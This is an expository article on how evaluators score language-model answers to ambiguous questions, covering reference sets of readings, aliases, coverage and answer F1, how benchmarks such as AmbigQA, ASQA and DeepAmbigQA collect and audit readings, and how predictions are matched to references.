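# Scoring Language-Model Answers to Questions with Several Plausible Readings

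## Questions with several correct answers

Language models often receive questions that have more than one correct answer because the wording can reasonably be read in more than one way. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of ambiguous factual questions with paragraph-long answers, gives the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" Charles X ruled until he abdicated on 2 August 1830, after the July Revolution, and Louis-Philippe took the oath as king on 9 August. Someone asking this question may have either man in mind, or may not know there were two.

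A *reading* of a question is a plausible interpretation of it. Two readings count as different only if they lead to different answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) defines ambiguity the same way. For example, Charles X ruled France in both March and June 1830, so asking who ruled it in March and asking who ruled it in June count as one reading. Instructions have readings too. One of the paper's examples is the database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading calls for a different query.

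An evaluator scores a response by comparing it with a *reference set*, a list of the readings and their correct answers. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) had already collected one for the French question by having annotators write a narrower question for each answer they found. The answer to "Who was the ruler of France until 2 August 1830?" is "Charles Philippe" or "Charles X", and the answer to "Who was the ruler of France after 9 August 1830?" is "Louis-Philippe".

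### Aliases and readings

The three names in that reference set refer to two kings. "Charles Philippe" and "Charles X" are *aliases*, two wordings of the same correct answer, and a response needs only one of them. "Louis-Philippe" answers a different reading of the question, and a response that leaves him out misses that reading however much it says about Charles X. The scorer should therefore take the best match among the aliases for each reading and count how many readings the response has answered.

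The best-match rule comes from benchmarks in which several people wrote down what was supposed to be the same answer. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, counts a prediction as correct if it exactly matches any of the reference answers. For partial credit, it measures the prediction's word overlap with each reference and keeps the highest score. The rule suits SQuAD because the differences between people's answers were mostly in inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

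For a question with *n* readings, the two rules fit together like this:

coverage = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all readings, of the best match between the response and that reading's aliases

A match scores 1 and a miss scores 0. The response "Charles X" matches an alias under the earlier reading and nothing under the later one, so its coverage is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Saparina and Lapata describe a standard measure with the same nested structure for Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous questions asked in conversation. It takes the best score over three wordings of each answer, then averages these scores over the different answers.

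A scorer that pools all three names and takes the best match gives "Charles X" full marks. A response that names both kings also gets full marks, so adding the second king doesn't raise the score. The opposite mistake is to treat each name as a separate target. A response naming Charles X and Louis-Philippe then scores two out of three, even though it is complete. "Charles X, also known as Charles Philippe" gets the same score, even though it omits Louis-Philippe.

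The official scoring of NQ-open pools reference answers by accepting a match with any of them. NQ-open is the open version of Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google, and systems must answer them from the whole of Wikipedia. Min and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 distinct references per test question, and their own model's score fell from 42.2% to 31.1% when they accepted only the first. Some of the lost points presumably came from aliases, which deserve credit, and some from answers to other readings, but a single pool of strings doesn't show how many came from each.

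### Precision, coverage and F1

Coverage alone is easy to inflate, since a list of every French monarch would include both kings. The usual remedy is to measure precision too. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to return several answers where the evidence supports them, defines both measures with three counts: the answers the model gave (*preds*), the reference answers it matched (*hits*), and all the reference answers (*refs*).

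- precision = hits / preds
- recall = hits / refs
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the reference answers stand for readings, recall is the same as coverage. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2 × hits / (preds + refs). The table shows how these scores vary across five possible responses to the French question. Its last column gives the result from a scorer that pools the names and awards full marks for any match.

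| Response | Preds | Hits | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Any match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles X | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Charles X; Louis-Philippe | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Charles X; Louis-Philippe; Napoleon | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Louis-Philippe; Louis XVIII | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Napoleon | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

F1, the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, is low when either one is low. A list of twenty monarchs that includes the right two has a coverage of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average of these is 0.55, while the F1 is 0.18.

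The name F1 can mislead because papers apply the same formula to different units. In SQuAD the units are words. If the answer is "King Charles X" and the reference is "Charles X", two of the answer's three words match, and they cover both words of the reference, so F1 is 0.8. In the table above the units are whole answers. Papers usually label this version F1ans or AnsF1, and "answer F1" is a safer name for it.

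### Committing, covering and asking

A model can respond to the French question in three ways. It can *commit* to one reading: "Louis-Philippe ruled France in 1830." It still commits if it states its assumption: "If you mean the end of the year, Louis-Philippe." It can *cover* several readings in one response: "Charles X ruled until 2 August 1830, and Louis-Philippe became king on 9 August, after the July Revolution." Or it can *ask* a clarifying question: "Do you mean before or after the July Revolution?" Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the same three options in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. They argue that none is always best, because a long answer is a nuisance on a voice device and a user at a desk may not want an extra exchange.

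A response can cover several readings in more than one format. ASQA requires a coherent paragraph that also explains why there are two answers. Saparina and Lapata prefer a list that pairs each answer with its reading, partly because other software can parse it and partly because some answers don't blend into prose. For example, two database queries that apply the budget differently can't be merged into one.

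The counts above can score the first two kinds of response. Committing to either king earns an answer F1 of 0.67, and covering both earns 1. The clarifying question contains no answer, so its coverage is 0 and its precision is 0 divided by 0, however sensible the question was. To score it fairly, the evaluator has to let the conversation continue. Berant and colleagues do this with a second model that plays the user. The test draws one reading at random and reveals it only to the simulated user. The simulated user replies to any clarifying question, reads the assistant's answer, and returns a final answer, which the scorer compares with the correct answer for that reading. A response that covers both readings does well because the simulated user can pick out the relevant part. A model that commits to one reading of the French question will be right about half the time if both readings are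 equally likely.

Models seldom ask for clarification unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put a thousand AmbigQA questions to ten models and had a judge model classify the responses. All ten are old by the standards of late 2026, the newest being GPT-4.1. Typically more than 95% of responses contained an answer, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80% of them. That figure somewhat overstates their ability, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. The classification also counts both committing to one reading and covering several as "answering", so it doesn't show how often the models mentioned a second reading.

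### Benchmarks with one reference answer

Most question-answering benchmarks assume that each question has a single correct answer, but this can be a poor fit for questions from real users, such as those in NQ-open. Five annotators answered each NQ-open test question, and Min and colleagues calculated that pairs of annotators agreed only 49.2% of the time on average. They attribute this largely to ambiguous questions. The figure somewhat overstates the disagreement because it is based on string matching, so annotators who wrote "Charles X" and "Charles Philippe" would count as disagreeing. But when Min and colleagues had their own annotators look for every plausible answer, the annotators found more than one for over half of the development and test questions.

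With a single reference, a benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong. If the reference is Charles X, the response "Louis-Philippe" scores zero, and the model appears not to know French history. Min and colleagues checked a small sample of their model's output by hand and found it correct on 13 of 20 questions (65%) that had only one answer, compared with about 42% on NQ-open as a whole. Twenty questions are too few to measure the gap precisely, but its direction is as expected. The problem also occurs outside search queries. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of reasoning, have more than one answer that the evidence supports.

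A single reference can also make a model look better than it is. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) built 173 questions about company filings, each with a "default" reading that a non-expert would supposedly assume and an "intended" reading that a hidden piece of context specifies. Asked for Meta's operating income in 2023, a model could correctly say $46.75 billion for the whole company or $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. When GPT-4o was given the relevant passages, the same outputs scored 37.0% against the default answers and 12.1% against the intended ones. This was the widest gap among the three models they regraded; GPT-5 scored 10.4% and 6.4%. The labels are debatable, since the default in the Meta example is the segment figure, though many people would take the question to be about the whole company. But the score depends on the choice of key whichever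 reading is called the default.

Wang and colleagues also showed five annotators the questions and passages without the hidden context, and asked what they would record as the correct answer. The annotators chose the default reading 66% of the time. They were unanimous on 93% of the items, and fewer than 8% reported noticing a second defensible answer. In Natural Questions, disagreement between annotators had indicated a problem, but here the annotators nearly always agreed, even though the questions were built to have two correct answers. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a question has only one reading.

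Newer factual benchmarks handle the problem mainly by excluding such questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, whose questions must have "a single, indisputable answer". Question writers had to ask "what year" instead of "when", and to ask which city the Obamas met in, because "where" could mean either Chicago or a law firm. Wei and colleagues still estimated an error rate of around 3%, with ambiguous questions among the most common faults. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned version from Google, removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported more than one distinct answer.

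Filtering gives a cleaner test of what a model knows, but it doesn't show how the model handles the questions that were removed. The grading rules that go with it can also penalize responses that cover several readings. SimpleQA's grader marks a response as incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with hedging. In one of its examples, the answer to a football question is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect. That is fair, since van Dijk did not score the goal in question. But if Louis-Philippe were the only reference for the French question, the same rule would give a grader grounds to reject a response that correctly named both kings.

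### From a response to a score

Scoring against several readings takes four steps, and each involves a choice that can change the result. The evaluator first collects the readings. For a question about who ruled France in 1830, this means discovering that the ruler changed that year. If the reference set omits Louis-Philippe, every response that correctly names him loses precision.

The next step is to match the answers in the response to those in the set. String comparison will accept "Louis-Philippe" and reject "the Citizen King", a nickname for the same man. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's response, may accept both but makes errors of its own.

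The evaluator then combines the matches into a score. Suppose a test consists of the French question and a question with a single answer, and a model answers "Charles X" to the first and gets the second right. Its average coverage is 0.75. The share of questions on which it answered every reading is 0.5, and the share on which it answered at least one is 1.

That leaves hedged responses, which avoid committing fully to an answer. "Probably Louis-Philippe, though it may have been Charles X" mentions both kings, but as rival guesses and without dates, so the user still cannot tell who ruled when. A scorer that counts names gives this response full coverage, while under SimpleQA's rule it is incorrect if the reference is Louis-Philippe.

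## How the set of readings is collected

A score against a reference set is only as reliable as the set, and nobody can be sure that a list of readings is complete. AmbigQA paid people to search for readings. Later projects use models to search, or build questions from a database so that a program can list their readings.

### AmbigQA's two stages of annotation

Min and colleagues hired crowd workers in February and March 2020 and split the work into two stages. In the first, workers called generators each received a question from NQ-open and a search box limited to English Wikipedia. The generator looked for every plausible answer and, if there were several, rewrote the question for each one with as few changes as possible. Generators also recorded aliases, and could skip questions that were ill-formed or too subjective.

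Searching matters because the wording of a question often gives no hint of a second reading. To see that "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two answers, a reader has to know that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Min and colleagues trained a small classifier to spot ambiguous questions from the wording alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label.

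In the second stage, a validator reviewed the lists that two generators had written for the same question. The validator could accept either list or both, or combine their valid parts into a new one. Validators could run their own searches and also saw the pages the generators had opened. They earned $0.15 per question, while generators earned $0.75, so validators presumably did little searching from scratch. Min and colleagues skipped validation when the two generators' answers matched exactly, which happened for 37% of questions.

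Only the 4,006 development and test questions went through this process. The other 10,036 of the dataset's 14,042 questions are for training, and each had one generator and no validator. Questions with more than one answer make up 47% of the training set, 51% of the development set and 56% of the test set. Min and colleagues attribute the low training figure to the single annotator, who presumably missed some readings. They attribute the difference between the development and test sets to NQ-open, whose test set has more of the difficult questions.

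They also sorted 100 random development questions by type of ambiguity. Some questions fit more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event references | 39% | The season of *Grey's Anatomy* in which Meredith and Derek marry: season 5 informally, season 7 legally |
| Properties | 27% | The number of episodes in a season: 25 without the bonus episode, 26 with it |
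| Entity references | 23% | Clay Matthews's career sacks: 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr., 91.5 for Clay Matthews III |
| Answer types | 16% | Who sings a song: the group Hillsong Live, or its lead singer Brooke Ligertwood |
| Time-dependency | 13% | When the new season of *Family Guy* comes out: a different date for each season |
| Multiple sub-questions | 3% | The British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement: Winston Churchill and Victor Hope |

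Time-dependent questions needed a special rule, because a question about the "new" season of a long-running show gains another answer every year. Generators rewrote such questions for at most the three most recent events before 1 January 2018. For *Family Guy* these were seasons 16, 15 and 14. The rule keeps the list short, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and a model that gives the date of the current season matches none of the three answers.

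### What the agreement figures mean

Min and colleagues measured agreement between generators by scoring one generator's list against the other's, and the average answer F1 was 60.8. The 37% of pairs that matched exactly scored 100, so the remaining pairs must have averaged about 38. If one generator finds a single answer and the other finds the same answer plus a second, the pair scores 67. Most of the pairs that differed must therefore have differed by more than one missed reading, or by wording that string matching did not treat as equivalent.

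Validators changed or rejected something in 24% of AmbigQA questions and accepted everything unchanged in the other 76%. Subtracting the questions whose lists matched exactly from that 76% leaves 39% of all questions, for which the validator accepted two different lists. AmbigQA therefore has more than one accepted reference set for some questions, and a response can score differently against each.

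The co-authors also compared their own judgments with the workers' on a sample of 50 validations, and the answer F1 was 89.0. Because validators start from the readings that the generators found, this figure shows that people largely agree about which proposed readings are valid, but it provides little evidence about readings that neither generator proposed.

ASQA provides better evidence on missed readings. Stelmakh and colleagues gave annotators 200 ambiguous questions without AmbigQA's list of readings and asked them to find the readings themselves and write a full answer. Their paragraphs contained 51.8% of the reference answers, compared with 98.4% for annotators who had the list. String matching exaggerates the shortfall when a writer uses an alias for an answer, but a human check of 45 questions gave nearly the same result, 52.7% against 94.3%. One trained person working alone therefore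 finds about half of the readings AmbigQA lists. Some of the missed readings may be ones that a sensible person would leave out.

### Doubtful readings in the set

Several groups have since found errors in AmbigQA, and the error rate depends heavily on the method used to check. Min and colleagues judged the reference to be wrong in 4% of a sample of 50 questions. Stelmakh and colleagues started with 7,207 questions that at least one AmbigQA annotator had marked as ambiguous. They dropped 417 with more than six readings (one had 46) because so many would not fit into a readable paragraph. Their annotators then raised concerns about the readings of 474 of the remaining 6,790 questions, or 7%. Stelmakh and colleagues removed all 474, though they noted that the annotators may have misunderstood some of the questions.

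Berant and colleagues also found some of the annotated readings implausible. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each question as ambiguous or unambiguous and kept only the questions where its classification matched the human label. After they also removed some of the unambiguous questions, 1,776 training and 382 development questions remained. This filter takes little effort, but it removes only whole questions. If a question has two plausible readings and one implausible one, the model will correctly classify it as ambiguous, and the implausible reading will stay in the set.

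People can repair a set of readings more carefully. For *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) selected 96 AmbigQA questions, wrote four new ones and corrected the readings of each by hand. They added missing readings, merged rewrites that led to the same answer and split rewrites that were still ambiguous. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", AmbigQA had six rewrites but only two answers, Jim Steinman as writer and producer and Bonnie Tyler as the original singer. AmbigQA also had some facts wrong. For example, it dated the filming of the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* to July 1974, a year too late. Tang and colleagues chose which questions to keep, so their corrections can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset.

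In the largest audit, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) inspected 2,000 AmbigQA questions and set aside 321 whose answers change over time. Of the remaining 1,679, they corrected wrong or outdated answers in 73, added missing answers to 56, relabeled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous, and relabeled 15 the other way. Their final counts imply that about 605 of the 1,679 were originally labeled ambiguous, so they rejected about a third of those labels. Most of these rejections reflect a different definition of ambiguity rather than carelessness by the original annotators.

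### Who decides what is plausible

In AmbigQA, an answer counts if annotators find support for it in Wikipedia and consider it plausible. Tang and colleagues ask instead whether the original wording supports more than one answer. They reject "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for which AmbigQA lists versions from 2017, 2016 and 2014, because only one version can be the latest. They also reject questions that ask two things at once, such as when and where the Winter Olympics began. These criteria exclude all of AmbigQA's sub-question type and at least some of its time-dependent questions. The exclusions seem right for a list of readings. Someone who asks for both the prime minister and the viceroy wants both names, so that question has one reading with a two-part answer.

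Lee and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict. Two answers belong to the same reading if one response can contain both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. AmbigQA lists a peak, a state and a country as separate answers to "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?", but all three describe the same spot, so Lee and colleagues merge them. They also merge items of a list, such as the filming locations of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, and aspects of one event, such as the band and the vocalist who perform a song. The last rule would remove many AmbigQA questions that are ambiguous in answer type, including the one about Hillsong Live.

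These choices affect scores. A response that names only the state has a coverage of 1/3 if the peak, the state and the country are three readings, but 1 if they are three acceptable answers to one reading.

The two audits can even conflict. AmbigQA listed three women as the answer to one rewrite of "Who is the girl in ZZ Top's 'Legs' video?" Tang and colleagues split that rewrite into three readings, one for each woman, while the list rule of Lee and colleagues would probably keep the three together.

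The disagreement comes partly from a difference in purpose. Lee and colleagues want to detect when a system should ask a clarifying question, which is unnecessary if one answer can cover every reading. The conflict test is less suitable for measuring coverage. For example, one response can name both kings of France in 1830 with their dates, so the test might treat the question as unambiguous. But a user told only about Charles X would be wrong about the rest of the year.

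All of these methods also treat each reading as either plausible or not. AmbigQA requires "equally plausible" answers, and Berant and colleagues assume that every listed reading is equally likely. This assumption is convenient but often false. Min and colleagues examined 50 questions by hand, and in 15 of them their model gave only one of several reference answers. In four of those 15, they thought the model had arguably picked the most likely answer, such as a song's famous performer rather than its little-known writer. Coverage gives both the same weight. A set could instead include a probability for each reading, but someone would have to estimate it without being able to ask the people who typed the questions into Google what they meant.

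### Finding alternatives with search models

Hand annotation is expensive, especially for questions that take several steps of reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues built an automatic pipeline for A²Search. The pipeline starts with questions that already have one reference answer and looks for other answers that the evidence supports.

1. Five search models attempt each question 16 times, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each attempt leaves a trajectory, which is a record of the model's reasoning, its searches, the passages it found and its final answer. For 49,938 questions this gave about 3.99 million trajectories.
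2. A filter removes answers that mean the same as the reference, along with exact duplicates. If a model never produced the reference answer in its 16 attempts, the filter discards all its attempts at that question, on the assumption that the question was too hard for it. This left 208,829 trajectories.
3. Four other models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, read each trajectory and vote on whether the evidence supports the answer. They can also vote "partially supported", which does not count in the answer's favour.
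4. A model groups the surviving answers by meaning, so that "five" and "5" become aliases and not separate answers.

The number of votes required in the third step makes a large difference. Two of the co-authors checked 100 accepted answers at each threshold.

| Votes required | Trajectories kept | Humans agreed the answer was valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% |
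| 4 | 9,655 | 99% |

Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of three votes. The agreement rate of 96% means that few of the added answers are wrong, but it does not measure how many valid answers the pipeline discarded. The table allows a rough estimate of that loss. One vote yields about 36,500 valid trajectories (64% of 56,986), and three votes yield about 18,700 (96% of 19,529), so the stricter threshold discards around half of the valid answers the pipeline had found.

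The final data has alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions. The share is highest in MuSiQue (27.6%) and lowest in 2Wiki (7.2%), both sets of multi-step questions. For Natural Questions it is 19.3%, far below the 47% that AmbigQA's single annotators found in training questions from the same source. The strict vote explains some of the gap. AmbigQA's annotators were also looking for several answers, while each search model was looking for one. AmbigQA's figure is also too high if Lee and colleagues are right.

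The filter in the second step can also delete correct answers. Suppose the reference for the French question is Charles X and a search model answers "Louis-Philippe" all 16 times. The pipeline treats the model as unable to handle the question and deletes its answer, even though it is correct. Louis-Philippe stays in the set only if another model gives both kings across its attempts. The pipeline is therefore least likely to find a second reading when models follow it much more often than the benchmark's reading.

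Automatic collection doesn't settle what counts as a different reading either. Zhang and colleagues present "Germany" and "Württemberg" as alternative answers to the question of where a prince's mother came from, and "Constantinople" and a palace in Constantinople as alternative places of death. By Lee and colleagues' rule, the palace and the city would be one answer at two levels of detail.

### Building questions from a knowledge graph

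*DeepAmbigQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses the readings before writing the question. It uses Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between entities, such as the link from a film to a cast member. Names that several entities share come from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. A program assembles a plan from seven operations, which include following a link, filtering results and taking the overlap of two lists. It runs the same plan once for each entity with the shared name, and a language model turns the plan into a question.

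One question is which films a cast member of *City of God* has directed. Two films have that title, one from 2002 and one from 2011. Running the plan on the 2002 film gives two titles, and running it on the 2011 film gives four. Each run is one reading of the question, and the answer for that reading is the full list of titles.

The dataset has 3,600 questions, half of them ambiguous, with an average of 3.3 readings for each ambiguous question. Fixed rules remove malformed plans and empty answers, and GPT-5-mini checks that each plan makes sense and that the question fits its answers. Three people then checked 90 of the ambiguous questions. They rated the wording 2.91 out of 3 for naturalness and found 91.2% correct. The 91.2% figure does not cover the lists of answers, because the annotators verified only the entities behind the shared name to save effort. Their agreement beyond chance was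 only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.53).

The method makes the set complete relative to Wikidata, which has gaps, and it covers only ambiguity in names. It also does not account for how likely a person is to mean each reading. In one example, "Americano" may refer to the 2011 film *Americano* or to the 1916 film *The Americano*. Few people who leave out "The" mean the 1916 film, but a response that ignores it loses coverage.

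Ji and colleagues tested ten models with a tool for searching Wikipedia. The best was GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. On the ambiguous questions, its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.48, and it gave exactly the right set of answers 13% of the time. On the unambiguous questions, its recall was 0.71 and it was exactly right 21% of the time. Long lists of answers are therefore hard even with a single reading, and ambiguity makes them harder. The ambiguous questions take slightly fewer steps on average (3.7 against 4.3), so longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop. Recall pools the answers from all readings, so a reading with four films counts for more than one with two.

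Much of the shortfall comes from failing to search for all the answers. In 71% of GPT-5's failures, the documents it retrieved lacked some of them. Prompting it to list the possible meanings of the name before searching raised its recall on ambiguous questions by 0.13.

### How errors in the set change the score

A missing reading and an implausible extra one distort scores in different ways. AmbigQA's original set of readings for "When did 'The Haves and the Have Nots' start?" includes the television series (28 May 2013), the stage play (2011) and three 2017 air dates of individual episodes. Tang and colleagues removed the episodes because someone asking when a show started is unlikely to mean a later episode. The table compares three responses under the corrected set, the original set and a hypothetical set that omits the play. Each cell gives precision, coverage and answer F1.

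| Response | Corrected set (2 readings) | Play missing (1 reading) | Original set (5 readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series only | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 / **1.00** | 1.00 / 0.20 / 0.33 |
| Series and play | 1.00 / 1.00 / **1.00** | 0.50 / 1.00 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 0.40 / 0.57 |
| All five dates | 0.40 / 1.00 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 1.00 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 1.00 / **1.00** |

The highest-scoring response changes with the set. When the play is missing from the set, a response that covers both readings loses half its precision, one that gives only the series gets a full score, and one that gives only the play scores zero. When the set includes the episodes, the sensible two-part response keeps perfect precision, but its coverage falls to 0.40, and a list that would puzzle most users scores best. A good response then practically cannot reach full coverage, which requires every listed reading.

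Missing readings favour models that commit to one reading, and extra readings favour models that list every reading. When a dataset has both errors, the ranking of two models can depend on which error is more common.

Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that missing readings considerably affect scores on AmbigQA. When they asked GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers, its precision was 55% on the original sets and 79% on the corrected ones. Its recall rose less, from 61% to 69%. One would expect this pattern if the original sets lacked correct answers that the model gave. However, the comparison is imperfect because the corrected sample has 100 selected questions and the original has 1,000. Tang and colleagues also counted only the reference answers that the model could reliably produce when given the narrower question.

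Replacing string matching with a judge model does not fix an incomplete set if the judge is given only that set. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 26 answers that a benchmark's reference-based labels marked as incorrect but human annotators found to be factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, a judge given only the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, and most of the wrong rejections occurred where the references were incomplete. The missing material included outdated facts as well as other valid answers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of missing readings.

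Feng and colleagues propose accepting any answer that matches the references and checking all others against evidence retrieved from the question alone. On new answers, the average of this method's error rates on correct and incorrect answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best existing grader. The method would keep a response that gives only the date of the play from being marked wrong, but it would not flag the episode dates, because they match the references. Its scoring table gives only 0.25 to a response that offers several candidates, so it would need changes before it could fairly grade one that covers both the series and the play.

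## Matching answers to readings and measuring coverage

Given a reference set, the scorer must decide which answers in a response match which readings, then compute a score from the matches. Small choices at this stage can double a system's score or reverse the ranking of two systems.

### AmbigQA's correctness score

AmbigQA asks for more than a list of answers. For each answer, the system must also rewrite the question so that this answer is the only correct one. Its output is therefore a set of *m* pairs, each with a rewritten question *x* and an answer *y*. The reference set has *n* pairs, one per reading, and each of these has a list of aliases in place of a single answer. No alias appears under two readings. Min and colleagues give each predicted pair a correctness score *c*:

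*c* = the highest value, over all readings, of (1 if *y* is an alias for that reading, otherwise 0) × *f*(*x*, the reference question for that reading)

The function *f* measures how similar the two rewritten questions are, from 0 to 1. The scores then add up as follows:

- precision = (sum of *c* over all predicted pairs) / *m*
- recall = (sum of *c* over all predicted pairs) / *n*

F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two. If *f* is always 1, the score depends only on the answers and is called answer F1. Two other versions use a similarity measure for *f*, so they also score the rewritten questions.

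One of the examples Min and colleagues give doesn't fit these formulas. For the question "Where was Snow White and the Huntsman filmed?", the reference set has three readings: the beach scenes (Marloes Sands Beach), the principal photography (the United Kingdom) and the castle (Gateholm island). Lee and colleagues, who merge the items of a list, would probably count these as one reading. An early baseline system, which guessed the readings from the wording without looking anything up, answered "Marloes Sands Beach" twice, once for filming "in 2017" and once for the first season of a television series, although *Snow White and the Huntsman* is a 2012 film.

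The formulas count both copies of the repeated answer as correct, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and answer F1 is 0.80. A better system that named both the beach and the United Kingdom would get the same score. But Min and colleagues report 0.80 for the better system and 0.40 for the one that repeated an answer. Only one of the three ways to treat the repeated answer gives 0.40.

| Treatment of the second copy | Precision | Recall | Answer F1 |
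|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit, as in the printed formula | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Removed before scoring | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Kept as an answer, but with no credit | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The published scores therefore imply that each reading can earn credit only once and that a repeat counts as a wrong answer. Anyone who reimplements the measure from the printed formula will overrate systems that repeat answers. Under that formula, naming the beach three times would earn a perfect score, and naming it four times would give a recall of 4/3.

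The penalty for repeating an answer is justified here because the second copy came with an invented reading, which would have misled a user. But a system that lists "Charles X" and "Charles Philippe" as separate answers to the French question also falls from 0.67 to 0.50, even though its output is merely redundant. Removing aliases of the same answer before scoring would be fairer in that case.

### One-to-one matching

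When an answer either matches or doesn't, the scorer can enforce this rule by crossing off each reading once an answer has matched it. Partial credit makes this harder because one answer can resemble several references. For example, the two release dates of the first Harry Potter film, 4 November 2001 and 16 November 2001, share two of their three words, so their word-overlap F1 is 0.67. If a response gives only the first date and the scorer uses the best match for each reading, coverage is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83, even though the response misses the second reading. Limiting each answer to one reading gives the correct coverage of 0.50.

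Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, adopted this restriction for lists of options. They added a clarifying question, such as "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?", to each of 5,653 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. An existing measure for comparing lists let several predicted options match the same reference option. They allowed at most one match per reference option, since each option is supposed to represent a different reading.

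The scorer must then choose which prediction to pair with which reference answer. Suppose a response contains two predictions, the reference set has two answers, and their similarities are as follows.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If predictions can be reused, each answer is matched to its highest-scoring prediction. That is prediction 1 for both answers, for a total of 1.7. Greedy one-to-one matching starts with the highest-scoring pair, prediction 1 with answer A at 0.9. This leaves prediction 2 with answer B at 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The best one-to-one matching pairs prediction 1 with B and prediction 2 with A, for a total of 1.5. Dividing each total by the number of readings, two, gives coverage of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.75.

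The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955 for assigning workers to tasks at the lowest cost, finds the best way to pair predictions with answers without trying every possibility. A scorer uses it to maximise similarity instead of minimising cost. The algorithm is convenient for short lists, but Saparina and Lapata, who cap their model at five readings, point out that trying every pairing would also be feasible. Five predictions and five answers can be paired in only 120 ways.

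Optimal matching prevents double counting, but coverage can still be wrong if the measure of similarity is poor. A response that gives 4 November and 14 November 2001 still has a coverage of 0.83, because the wrong second date shares two words with the right one. Word overlap can also miss a match between two correct answers. Saparina and Lapata note that "The early Polish state" and "Poland" have an overlap of zero, though both are correct answers to the same reading of a question about who ruled Silesia.

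They therefore also report scores from a judge model, and the two methods can rank systems differently. On the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA, they prompted two versions of the same large Qwen3 model to list readings with their answers. The standard version scored higher than the reasoning version on word overlap, 55.2 to 47.8, but the reasoning version had higher recall under the judge, 66.2% to 63.1%. The judge was a small Qwen3 model whose accuracy differed from that of a much larger Qwen3 model by only 1.4% on average. Because related models may make the same mistakes, this is modest evidence that the judge is right.

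Length can distort partial credit too. Lee, Kim and colleagues calculate precision by dividing the length of the text an answer shares with the reference by the length of the answer. They compared a small model trained to give short answers with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that replied in full sentences, after telling both which reading was meant. InstructGPT's precision was 7.4% and the small model's was 58.0%, but InstructGPT's responses contained a correct answer more often (43.2% against 35.8%). Its responses averaged 27.3 words and the reference answers 2.6, so even a response of average length that included the full reference answer would have had a precision of about 10%.

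### Scoring the rewritten question

Answer F1 doesn't measure whether each answer is matched to the right reading. A response stating that Louis-Philippe ruled France until 2 August 1830 and Charles X ruled after 9 August has an answer F1 of 1, even though it swaps the two kings. AmbigQA's other two measures are meant to catch this kind of error by comparing the rewritten questions.

The first, F1-BLEU, uses BLEU for *f*. BLEU is a machine-translation metric that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. It suits this task badly because AmbigQA's annotators changed as few words as possible, so most of each reference question is identical to the original. Min and colleagues tested a baseline that copied the original question next to each answer. On development questions with several answers, its F1-BLEU was 15.9, while the model they had trained to rewrite questions scored 14.3.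 When both received the correct answers in advance, the baseline scored 47.4 and the trained model 40.1.

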